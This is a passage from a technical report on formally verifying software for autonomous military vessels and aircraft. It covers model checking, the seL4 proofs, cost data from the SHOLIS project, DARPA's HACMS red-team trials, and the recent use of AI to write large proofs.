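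A proof about real code also needs an exact model of the programming language. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives two nearly identical programs that multiply the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For *n* = 30, the Haskell version returns the right answer, which has 33 digits. The OCaml version returns 458793068007522304, because the right answer is too large for OCaml's ordinary fixed-size integers. A proof that assumes integers have no size limit therefore holds for the Haskell program but not the OCaml one.

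### Searching every order of events

Model checking searches every reachable state, so it needs no invariant. Such a search found the invented boat under power while on a tow line. Model checking is especially useful when several programs run at once.

Suppose an armed boat runs two programs at the same time. The firing program checks that the operator's authorisation is still in force, then sends the gun a command to fire. The withdrawal program cancels the authorisation, then sends the operator a confirmation. The property to check is that the boat never fires after it has confirmed a withdrawal. Two programs of two steps each can interleave in six ways, and a model checker finds one that violates the property:

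1. The firing program checks the authorisation, which is in force.
2. The withdrawal program cancels the authorisation.
3. The withdrawal program sends the confirmation.
4. The firing program sends the command to fire.

This list is a counterexample, and engineers can replay it to see what went wrong. It is more useful than a failed attempt at a proof, which may only mean that nobody has found a proof yet. Ordinary tests might never reveal the fault, because the gap between checking and firing may last a few millionths of a second.

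One repair is to make the check and the command a single step that no other program can interrupt. Only three orderings then remain, and none of them violates the property. But the model treats firing as instantaneous. If a real gun takes half a second to respond, it can still fire after the operator receives the confirmation. The model checker will find this only if somebody adds the gun's delay to the model.

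### Ruling out a class of errors

Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyser is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it checks for, such as division by zero. It typically achieves this by calculating, for each variable, a range that includes every value the variable can take. The range may also include values that never occur, which is called over-approximation.

*seL4*, a paper by the team that verified the operating-system kernel of that name, gives a small example. A program divides *x* by *y* if *x* is less than *y*, and otherwise divides *y* by *x*. Two tests, one with *x* = 4 and *y* = 2 and the other with *x* = 8 and *y* = 16, execute every line and every branch. The program still divides by zero when *x* = −1 and *y* = 0, or when *x* = 0 and *y* = −1. An analyser given only that *x* and *y* are 32-bit integers will report both divisions as possible errors,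 because either variable could be zero.

The analyser can also report an overflow error that the team does not mention. The lowest 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648 and the highest is 2,147,483,647, so dividing the lowest by −1 gives a result too large to store. If the surrounding code keeps *x* and *y* between 1 and 1,000, none of these errors can happen, and the analyser can establish this for all one million pairs at once.

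An analyser that tracks only the range of each value can raise false alarms. Suppose a program divides by *a*² + 1, where *a* is between −10 and 10. A simple analyser multiplies the range by itself as if the two factors could be different numbers. It gets −100 to 100 for *a*², and therefore −99 to 101 for the divisor. That range includes zero, so the analyser raises an alarm, although the division is safe because a square is never negative.

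A more precise analyser would avoid this alarm but would raise others. Rice's theorem implies that any tool that always finishes will miss errors or raise false alarms on some programs. Someone has to examine each alarm, and a team that receives hundreds may stop taking them seriously, as EDS feared would happen with the Chinook's anomalies. A program that raises no alarms is free of the class of errors the analyser checks for, but it may still steer the boat the wrong way.

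### How proofs cope with size

The invariant for the nearest vessel fits on one line, but a large program needs many invariants, and every part of the program has to preserve them. Heiser (2026), in a later article also called *seL4*, explains that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification means about four times the work.

Abstraction reduces the work by leaving out details that don't affect the property. Engineers prove the property for a simpler model, then prove that the real program can do only what the model allows. The invented boat's model, for example, needed only one speed setting.

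Restricting the programming language also makes proof easier. The seL4 team wrote its kernel in C but banned several common features. Programmers could not use "goto" to jump to another part of the code or call a function through a stored address, because both make it harder to establish what will run next. They also could not take the memory address of a local variable, because other code could then change that variable and the proof would have to allow for this everywhere. The team describes the result as a compromise between convenient proofs and the restrictions the kernel programmers were willing to accept.

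The most powerful method is to verify each component separately. Each component has a contract listing what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Engineers prove that each component meets its contract, then check that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee. Heiser calculates that splitting a system into *k* equal parts could at best cut the verification effort to 1/*k* of the original, though he calls this highly optimistic.

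Suppose one company supplies a boat's tracking software and another supplies its steering software. The tracker measures the distance to another vessel and guarantees that each measurement is at most two seconds old when sent. The steering software assumes that the latest measurement it has is at most two seconds old and that no vessel approaches faster than 20 metres a second. It holds course only while that measurement is over 90 metres. If both assumptions hold, the other vessel can have come at most 40 metres closer since the measurement, so it is more than 50 metres away whenever the boat holds course.

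The shipyard then connects the two programs through a network that can delay messages by three seconds when busy. Distances may now be five seconds old, and a vessel can come 100 metres closer in that time, so the boat may hold its course until it hits something. Both companies' proofs are still correct, but combining them relied on the false assumption that a distance that is fresh when it leaves the tracker is still fresh when the steering software uses it.

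If the network had a contract too, the final check would fail, because two seconds plus three is more than two. But someone has to realise that the network needs one. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, warned in her keynote abstract that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability" (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, 2026). This matters to a navy that buys its autonomy software separately from its boats, because both suppliers may think the connection isn't their job.

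### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one fault in it can cause any amount of damage. A microkernel, such as seL4, keeps this part as small as possible. seL4 allocates memory and processor time, passes messages and does little else. File systems and most device drivers run as ordinary programs, which the kernel keeps separate from each other.

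A team in Australia completed the first proof of the seL4 kernel's C code on July 29, 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, the language closest to machine instructions. The proof took 200,000 lines, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

The team proved functional correctness, meaning the C code always does what the specification describes. They wrote three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last. For example, the abstract specification allows the kernel to run any program that is ready, or none. The executable specification fixes the order by priority, with programs of equal priority taking turns. The C code uses lists and pointers to carry out this order quickly.

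The team then proved that for every step the C code can take, the executable specification allows a matching step, and the abstract specification allows a step that matches that one. The three descriptions still match after each step, so the same argument applies to the next step, and therefore to runs of any length. The model lets ordinary programs make any change to the memory they can access, so the proof also covers faulty and malicious programs, including ones nobody has written yet.

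Interleavings would have made the proof much harder, so the designers removed most of them. The proof covers the kernel running on only one processor. The kernel also blocks interrupts (signals from hardware devices) while it is working, and checks for them only at a few chosen points.

Under the stated assumptions, the seL4 kernel never crashes, enters an endless loop or writes outside its allotted memory. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on methods and tools that other projects could reuse. Designing, coding and documenting the kernel took only about two and a half person-years.

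The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembler code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. For some processors, separate tools have since proved that the machine code does the same as the C code, so the compiler no longer needs to be trusted. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembler on Arm processors are correct, that caches (small, fast memories inside the processor) are managed correctly, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. In the part of the proof about how the kernel reads its own memory, people had to list the necessary conditions by hand, and the computer could not check that the list was complete.

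According to Heiser, by March 2026 the kernel had 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and its proofs had well over a million lines. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, has since reported two more results. In June it proved functional correctness, on RISC-V processors, for the version of seL4 that strictly limits each program's processor time. That version would suit a boat whose steering shares a computer with less urgent tasks. In August it completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, which show that one program cannot learn another's information without permission. Work on systems with several processor cores continues, and the start-up code still has no proof.

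These proofs apply only to particular builds of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists which proofs exist for which processors and settings. For Intel-type processors, it lists only a proof of functional correctness, which doesn't cover the optimised code for frequent operations. A buyer who hears that a drone "runs seL4" therefore needs to know which build it runs to tell which proofs apply.

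A proof can miss a fault if one of its assumptions is wrong. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes a fault that let a program with enough permissions crash the entire system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The fault was in every earlier version for the affected Arm processors, including the verified builds, because the proof had assumed that cache maintenance was harmless. Another fault, which also affected verified builds, could let one program overwrite a value in another's processor register.

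A further release followed an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic reported a number of the problems fixed in that release, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The crash happened in one of the few places where faults could remain, according to the published assumptions, though it still hurts the kernel's reputation for never crashing. The auditors could concentrate on those places because the proofs covered the rest.

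### From a need to the sea

Proof can cover only some of the steps between what a navy needs and what a boat does at sea.

| Step | Question | What proof can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Need to specification | Does the specification describe what people need? | Only whether it has particular properties |
| Specification to detailed model | Does the design follow the specification? | Yes |
| Model to source code | Does the code follow the design? | Yes |
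| Source code to machine code | Did the compiler translate correctly? | Yes, with additional tools |
| Machine code to hardware | Does the processor carry out the instructions correctly? | Properties of the chip's design, but not whether a particular chip works |
| Hardware to world | Do the sensors, rudder and sea behave as assumed? | No |

A landing in Warsaw in 1993 shows how a specification can fail to capture the need behind it. As Jackson explains in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, an Airbus A320's software was meant to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so it had to disable reverse thrust unless it received pulses from turning wheels. The runway was wet and the tyres skimmed over the water without turning, so the software disabled reverse thrust after the aircraft had landed. The aircraft overran the runway, although the software had met its requirement. Jackson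 recommends stating critical properties in terms of the real world. If the requirement referred to the aircraft being on the ground, people would be more likely to ask whether wheel pulses are a reliable sign that it has landed.

No proof can completely close the gap between a specification and what people intend, because their intentions remain partly informal. According to Heiser, the seL4 team narrowed this gap by proving that a system that meets the specification can protect secrets, prevent unauthorised changes and keep services available.

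Recent work with AI has concentrated on machine code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors, from 239 starting points. They cover inputs smaller than 64 megabytes in a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Because the proofs apply to compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer.

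A proof of functional correctness does not cover speed either. A boat that turns the right way two seconds late may collide. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, argues that timing needs its own guarantee. Worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest an operation can take. Heiser explains that an earlier WCET analysis of seL4 went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its processors take to execute each instruction. Researchers have since redone the analysis for RISC-V processors with public designs.

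### Where verified systems have failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and their co-workers examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, to find where verified software goes wrong in practice. Each prototype spreads data across several computers that must stay consistent even if messages go missing or, in some cases, machines crash. Boats that share a picture of their surroundings face a similar problem.

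The researchers read the code, tested it and found 16 faults. Eleven were in or around the shim, a thin layer of mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. In more than eight months of searching, they found no faults in the protocols that keep the computers consistent. Such protocols are hard to implement, and established systems without proofs had many protocol faults.

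In Verdi, the shim layer erased the old saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but the program used messages that can get lost or arrive twice. A duplicate could overwrite a newer value with an older one. Even code generated from a verified function crashed when a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

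The specification faults are more worrying, because a proof can succeed without establishing what people think it establishes. IronFleet had code to ensure that a repeated request took effect only once. The researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require that behaviour. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. In a weapon, the same omission could allow two shots to be fired if an order to fire were duplicated.

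Three prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed faults in other parts, such as the operating system. Still, the seL4 crash of 2026 fits the pattern, since it also arose where verified code interacted with operations that the proof assumed were correct. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems and no faults in its shim layer, so extending the proof probably helps. Where that takes too much work, engineers can focus their tests on the places where the proof stops. The researchers' toolkit does this and detects 13 of the 16 faults.

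Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* similarly argues that many teams have implemented Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, from a formally specified design, but their code is only as sound as their assumptions. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in making this argument, but Fonseca and colleagues' findings support it.

### Can anybody prove a machine correct?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that no one can prove what a physical machine will do. Logic applies to abstract programs, he wrote, but a running program depends on a physical device, and only experience can show how that device behaves.

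Even when a proof is correct, a hardware fault can make the system violate what was proved. For example, a boat proved never to fire without authorisation may do so if a cosmic ray flips the bit that records whether it has authorisation. The seL4 Foundation also uses cosmic rays as an example, and accepts that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

Proof is still useful despite this objection. If the proof is sound and its specification is right, the boat can fire wrongly only if an assumption fails. Engineers can measure how often the memory makes errors, which is usually easier than measuring how often new software fails, because many identical chips are already in use. Fetzer's point also applies to testing, since a trial on one boat is evidence about another only if their hardware behaves alike.

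The objection is stronger when there is an enemy, because measured rates of random memory errors don't predict errors that someone causes deliberately. Heiser mentions Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. The seL4 team itself advised anyone who wants to defeat the kernel to look at its assumptions.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had raised a different objection in the 1970s. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, teach it and use it. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so nobody should trust them. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) returns to this argument now that AI writes programs that people do not fully understand and also makes them easier to verify.

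Proofs have become far longer since then. Anthropic's computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to SiliconANGLE. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length of Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries at a billion lines. At the 150 lines an hour that Fagan recommended for inspecting code, one person working full time would need about 3,700 years to read those billion lines.

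Nobody needs to read the whole proof, because a computer can check every step. A proof checker like Isabelle/HOL has a small core that checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, and the seL4 team estimates that an independent checker would take only a few hundred lines of code. People can read that much, and different groups can write their own checkers. A mistake in the proof could survive only if the checker had a fault that let that particular mistake through. This is a good answer to the objection from De Millo and his colleagues, and much better evidence than a person's review of a proof hundreds of pages long.

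It applies only to the core, however. Two of the three tool faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the software around the checkers, and either could have let incorrect programs pass. People also have to read the theorem, including the specification and every definition it uses, because a computer cannot determine whether the theorem states what they want. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the main difficulty is now writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but they are probably right.

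### A rule of engagement as a formula

Rules of engagement specify when armed forces may use force. Suppose that a boat may fire at a vessel only if the vessel is inside a permitted area, an operator has authorised the attack within the last 60 seconds, and the boat has received no ceasefire order. For a vessel *v* and a time *t*, engineers could write:

fire(*v*, *t*) → inside(*v*, *t*) ∧ authorised(*v*, *t*) ∧ ¬ceasefire(*t*)

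The arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The software can calculate each term from coordinates, clocks and messages, so a proof can establish that no run of the code violates the formula. But "inside" means that the boat's estimate of the vessel's position is inside the area. An enemy can make that estimate wrong by feeding the boat false satellite navigation signals.

A further condition might be that the vessel must be a warship. The software can't check this directly, so programmers might substitute a score of at least 0.95 from an image classifier, just as the software in Warsaw used wheel pulses as a proxy for being on the ground. The proof would then establish that the boat never fires at anything that scores less, but it wouldn't rule out firing at a trawler that scores 0.97.

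The law of war also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Programmers could assign numbers to the harm and the advantage, but a proof would show only that the software compares those numbers correctly. Somebody would still have to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a radar station would justify, and the answer may change during the battle. A narrower rule, such as never firing within 500 metres of a vessel that has identified itself as civilian, is much easier to write as a formula. Commanders and lawyers can then debate whether the rule is strict enough.

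Writing the rules as formulas is useful even before any code exists. Suppose a second rule requires the boat to fire at any missile boat that comes within two kilometres. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of formulas, can show that the two rules conflict when a missile boat comes that close while the radio link is down. The second rule requires the boat to fire, but the first forbids it because no new authorisation can arrive. A commander then has to decide which rule takes priority, preferably before the boat leaves harbour.

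## What has proof found on real projects, and at what cost compared with testing?

Proof may take the least effort when engineers use it to find contradictions in the rules before any code exists. The best evidence comes from a British naval project of the 1990s whose engineers recorded how many faults they found in each phase and how much effort it took.

### SHOLIS

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It stores the limits for each type of helicopter and raises an alarm when sensor readings exceed them. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes how Praxis Critical Systems developed the software for Britain's Ministry of Defence.

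The engineers turned more than 4,000 requirements in English into a specification of about 300 pages, written partly in Z, a mathematical notation that describes how each operation changes a system's state. They wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language that comes with proof tools. The program had about 14,000 lines of executable statements, and the project took 19 person-years.

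Two engineers wrote roughly 150 proofs about the specification, mostly by hand, filling 500 pages. Most checked that each operation had a possible result in every situation where the crew might use it. For example, suppose an operation adds 1 to a setting that may never exceed 10. If the setting is already 10, the specification both requires and forbids 11, so no program could satisfy it.

The tools generated about 9,000 conditions that had to be true for the code to be correct. About 3,100 concerned the program's functions and safety, and 5,900 ruled out errors such as division by zero. The tools proved 6,800 of the conditions automatically, and engineers dealt with the rest, nearly always using an interactive proof tool.

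*The Value of Verification* (1999), an earlier version of the paper, lists each phase's share of the faults and of the effort. The last column is the share of faults divided by the share of effort, given only for the phases whose main purpose was to find faults.

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.5 | 5 | |
| Proof of the specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
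| High-level design | 1.5 | 2 | |
| Detailed design, coding and informal testing | 26.5 | 17.5 | |
| Unit testing | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Integration testing | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| System validation testing | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Acceptance testing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Management, safety work and other | 8 | 32 | |

The four formal test phases found 39% of the faults and took 37% of the effort, while the two kinds of proof found 21.5% and took 6.5%. For the same effort, proof of the specification found almost three times as many faults as system validation testing, the most productive kind of test, and ten times as many as unit testing, which checks small pieces of code separately and took a quarter of the project's effort.

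The figure for proof leaves out the effort of writing the specification in Z, because Praxis would have written it anyway. For a company that wrote one only for the proofs, the specification's 5% would raise the total from 2.5% to 7.5%. The ratio would then fall to 2.1, about the same as for system validation testing and more than three times that for unit testing.

The order of the phases also matters, because specification proof came first, when more faults remained. Code proof mostly came after unit testing. King and colleagues sampled the faults that unit testing had found and confirmed that code proof should have caught those too.

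Another comparison partly avoids this problem. After two teams had reviewed the specification, the provers found 50 more faults in it. Over the same period and with similar effort, engineers writing 300 pages of system tests from the same specification found four. The test writers had a different job, so the counts aren't a fair comparison of the two methods, but they show that the two reviews had missed many faults.

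Proof also missed faults that testing found. The proof tools could not analyse rounding precisely, and testing found faults in two small but critical calculations, the kind of problem that caused the Patriot's failure at Dhahran. Many of the faults found during system validation came from the requirements or their translation into Z, so the code could match its specification and still be wrong. However, a failed code proof revealed a way to put the system into an invalid state, which took only a few button presses to reproduce once the developer understood it.

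SHOLIS was a commercial project, and nobody built the system a second time without proofs for comparison, so it is not known how many of the 50 specification faults would have reached a ship. The engineers found only 330 faults in total and did not rank them by severity. The people who did the proofs were experienced mathematicians, and Praxis, which sold the SPARK tools, employed most of the people who wrote the paper. The software was a single process on a single processor, and King and colleagues doubted that they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. A group of cooperating patrol boats would be such a system. The project does show that a commercial team could do proof on this scale for a small part of its budget.

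### What aircraft makers stopped testing

Lockheed used SPARK for the mission software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Its roughly 200,000 lines of code coordinate the aircraft's other systems. Martin Croxford of Praxis and James Sutton of Lockheed explain the method in a paper reprinted in Praxis Critical Systems' brochure *SPARK*. Engineers wrote each requirement as a table that gave the output for every combination of input ranges, then turned the table into a postcondition in the code. This worked well because the software performed many simple, independent functions.

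After the aircraft was certified, a British company, Aerosystems International, analysed all the aircraft's software. It found significant safety-critical errors in code that had met the standard for the most critical class of airborne software. The SPARK code had a tenth as many remaining errors as ordinary Ada code, which had a tenth as many as C code.

According to the brochure, Lockheed had not originally carried out the proofs, and the SPARK code had been through only the simplest analysis, so this hundredfold difference should not be credited to proof. It is better evidence for using a restricted language with automatic checks, an option for projects that cannot afford proofs. The evidence is still weak, because code in different languages probably also did different jobs. The brochure also reports that Lockheed's testing cost less than a fifth of the industry norm, but it is sales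 material and doesn't show how this figure was calculated.

Airbus went further and replaced unit testing with proof for parts of the critical software on the A400M military transport and the A380 and A350 airliners (Moy and Ledinot, 2013, *Testing or Formal Verification*). An engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each function in the C code, and a tool tries to prove that the function meets them.

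Airbus dropped unit testing, which on SHOLIS had found few faults for the effort it took. It kept integration testing, including tests of timing and of how the software interacts with hardware, because it still writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary language. It also checks that the compiler has preserved what the proofs established, and has people look for code that can never run. Even with this extra work, Airbus spent less effort overall, mainly because the proofs made maintenance easier.

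Dassault's proofs replaced an analysis that people had done by hand, though this case too is sometimes described as replacing tests. The analysis checked whether abnormal inputs could push values inside the flight control software of its Falcon business jets out of their permitted ranges. Control engineers spent about a person-month on it for every release. Setting up an automatic version also took about a person-month, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one. An expert may have to revise the automatic analysis after a substantial change to the algorithms. Even so, for military software that is updated often, evidence that a computer can regenerate is much more suitable than test hours that start again from zero.

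Compilers allow something closer to a controlled comparison between proved and unproved software. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that John Regehr's team found 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. The compilers included CompCert, which took about three person-years to write and prove correct. The team found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. The bugs they did find in CompCert were in an unproved part and in the model of the hardware.

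The same tests therefore produced very different results for proved and unproved code. CompCert also does less than competing compilers to speed up programs, which leaves fewer places for bugs. Its compiled programs run about 12% slower than those from a widely used compiler at a common setting.

### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried proof on whole vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme's aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without pilots aboard.

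The programme began by giving professional attackers six weeks with the vehicles and their documentation and source code. According to Fisher and colleagues, the attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the attackers compromised Little Bird's software in less than an hour.

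Engineers then rebuilt much of the software in three 18-month phases. Each aircraft ended up with a flight computer and a separate mission computer that communicated with the ground.

| Part | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's operating system | seL4 | seL4 |
| Flight computer's operating system | eChronos, formally verified | VxWorks, not formally verified |
| Flight control | Rewritten in a memory-safe language | Outer control loops rewritten in that language |
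| Camera software | Unverified, isolated by seL4 | Unverified, isolated by seL4 |

DARPA (2025) describes about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code as rewritten "with formal methods". The new language, Ivory, mainly guaranteed memory safety, so attackers could not use a common kind of programming error to corrupt the computer's memory. Engineers did not prove all of the rewritten code functionally correct, but they did prove that the quadcopter ignores any malformed or unauthenticated message and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. For Little Bird, engineers proved functional correctness for two small pieces of software, one that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area and one that determines whether it is on the ground.

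After the first phase, the attackers had another six weeks and could not break into the quadcopter. After the second phase, they received full administrator access to the Linux software aboard each aircraft. They wrecked the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the Linux compartment or disturb the flight. At the end of the programme, they attacked the Little Bird helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard. They used an infected USB device and camera software that already contained malicious code, but neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

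This is impressive because the attackers had easily broken into both aircraft before the rebuild. SHOLIS had no such before-and-after comparison. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later failed to break into the quadcopter too, according to *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an article by Army and DARPA staff. But the engineers also added authentication and encryption, which would have helped even without proofs. And a failed attack is a kind of test, so another team with more time might still find a way in.

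The proofs did not cover what an autonomous aircraft should decide to do. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even a command to crash, because they did not want to limit what a military operator could order. Jamming could still block commands, and DARPA assumed the hardware was correct.

The quadcopter's camera application looked for objects of a chosen colour and drew boxes around them. It was the closest thing on board to target recognition, and the team left it unverified to represent the ordinary software that real aircraft carry. seL4 stops such an application from corrupting the flight software, but it does not ensure that the boxes surround the right objects. If the aircraft steered towards the boxes, a box around the wrong object would still send it the wrong way.

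The software that keeps Little Bird inside its permitted area limits the harm from such mistakes. It is a form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor checks a complex controller and switches to a safe action when the system is about to cross a limit.

### What followed HACMS

DARPA has since funded tools that repair software whose source code is lost, check incoming data and modernise old programs. Mills and colleagues report that in one test on the MRZR, a light military vehicle, attackers who got into the system could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. They also cite a DARPA estimate that wide use of formal methods could remove 80% to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, though nobody has yet tested this across the military.

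In *Provable Security*, a presentation given in May, the Pentagon official Shull (2026) counted over 20 cases in which acquisition programmes had adopted DARPA's formal methods. Shull also mentioned a 2025 assessment of one product that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but gave no figures. A quarter of a century after SHOLIS, the Pentagon is still trying to find out what proof costs and saves, and pilot projects to collect better data run until 2028.

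One of the newer programmes, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary software engineers use proof tools. It lasts 42 months, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*. Trustworthy Systems, a research group on a PROVERS team led by Collins Aerospace, says the team's first phase began in March 2024, so the work was still under way in 2026.

Collins Aerospace (2025) put existing software from the programme's test platform into an isolated compartment on seL4 without changing its source code. According to the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, the team was applying its tools to several autonomy platforms, including one of Collins's own mission systems. In a separate project, Galois used a tool developed further under PROVERS to verify an Ethernet driver for a deployed system. Its engineers had to work out the device's behaviour from a datasheet, so the proof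 depends on the datasheet being right.

These components and tools are useful, but they don't make up a proved autonomous vehicle. Cofer, who now works on PROVERS at Collins, acknowledged in an abstract for CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026) that defence and aerospace companies still face barriers to adopting formal methods.

### Proofs written by AI

One of those barriers has been a shortage of experts. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes an effort to verify the standard library of Rust, a memory-safe programming language. In the first year, contributors wrote 725 small programs for running a model checker on the library and more than 50 other proofs, almost all by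 hand, before manual work reached its limit.

AI can now do much of this work, but it failed in one experiment. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a PROVERS experiment at Collins that used a textbook example, the temperature controller of an infant incubator. The researchers asked an OpenAI coding model to turn English requirements into contracts for the controller's components. The model worked for 33 minutes, processed about 19 million tokens (fragments of text) and could not complete a single contract.

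They then extracted rules for writing contracts from an example that had already passed verification. With these rules and the verifier's error messages, a model produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of requirements, using about a quarter as many tokens as the failed attempt. In a further experiment, the system took less than 20 minutes to repair its own code, which started with about 17 type errors, and pass every proof.

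The second attempt also used a newer model, so the rules may not be the only reason it did better. An incubator with published requirements is also much easier to verify than a patrol boat. But both models are now well behind the best available. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries, also from 2026, show that AI can write proofs about ordinary compiled software, and on a far larger scale.

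Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that people can trust very long proofs written by machines. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof had 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and was about 85 times as long as the original seL4 proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the result and checked a later version with only 76,000 lines. The length of a first machine-made proof may therefore be a poor measure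 of how difficult the theorem has to be to prove.

A proof about software may rest on a faulty specification, though its length is no longer a good reason to distrust it. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines and have agreed on its meaning since 1859, whereas the SHOLIS specification filled 300 pages and still had at least 50 faults after two reviews.

### The cost of deciding what to prove

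If AI had written the SHOLIS proofs with no human effort, the project would have saved at most 6.5% of its effort. If the proofs had also made unit testing unnecessary, it would have saved up to another 25%, so AI-written proofs may save more effort by replacing tests than by removing the work of writing proofs by hand. The seL4 proof took several times as much work as building the kernel, so AI could have removed most of that project's effort.

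The remaining work is largely deciding what the software should do, and this probably becomes the main cost for a project that relies heavily on proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest that CompCert needed much less effort than seL4 partly because its specification is simpler. A compiler has to produce a program that behaves like the original, whereas nobody can describe a correct kernel so briefly. A patrol boat's software is more like the kernel. AI can also draft its specification, but commanders, lawyers and sailors still have to decide whether the draft is what they want.

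A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that a program can satisfy it without doing anything useful. For example, a boat that never fires satisfies the patrol boat's firing rule. A contract with contradictory assumptions is worse, because every program satisfies it. The proof succeeds in both cases, so a successful proof does not reveal that the specification is vacuous.

One way engineers can notice this is by using a solver to check whether all the assumptions can be true together. They can also state what must happen as well as what must not. The SHOLIS team proved that the system warns the crew when conditions are outside the limits, and that it raises no alarm when they are inside. An alarm that always sounded would have met the first requirement but not the second, and might have prevented a helicopter from landing safely.

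Another way to check a specification is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification by disabling the program's protection against repeated requests. A tool can make thousands of such changes automatically, and each harmful change that still passes the proof check points to something the specification leaves out. This should be routine for any weapon whose developers rely on proof, because it costs little and doesn't require an expert to read the proof.

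None of these checks will find a requirement that is precise, consistent and wrong. On SHOLIS, people sometimes found such faults because writing a proof forced them to read closely. King and colleagues classify 32 faults from the proofs about preconditions. In ten of them, the proof had not failed, but the person writing it noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour or left some value undefined. If AI writes the proofs, nobody has to read the specification that closely, and this benefit may disappear unless people or other AI models review the specification separately.

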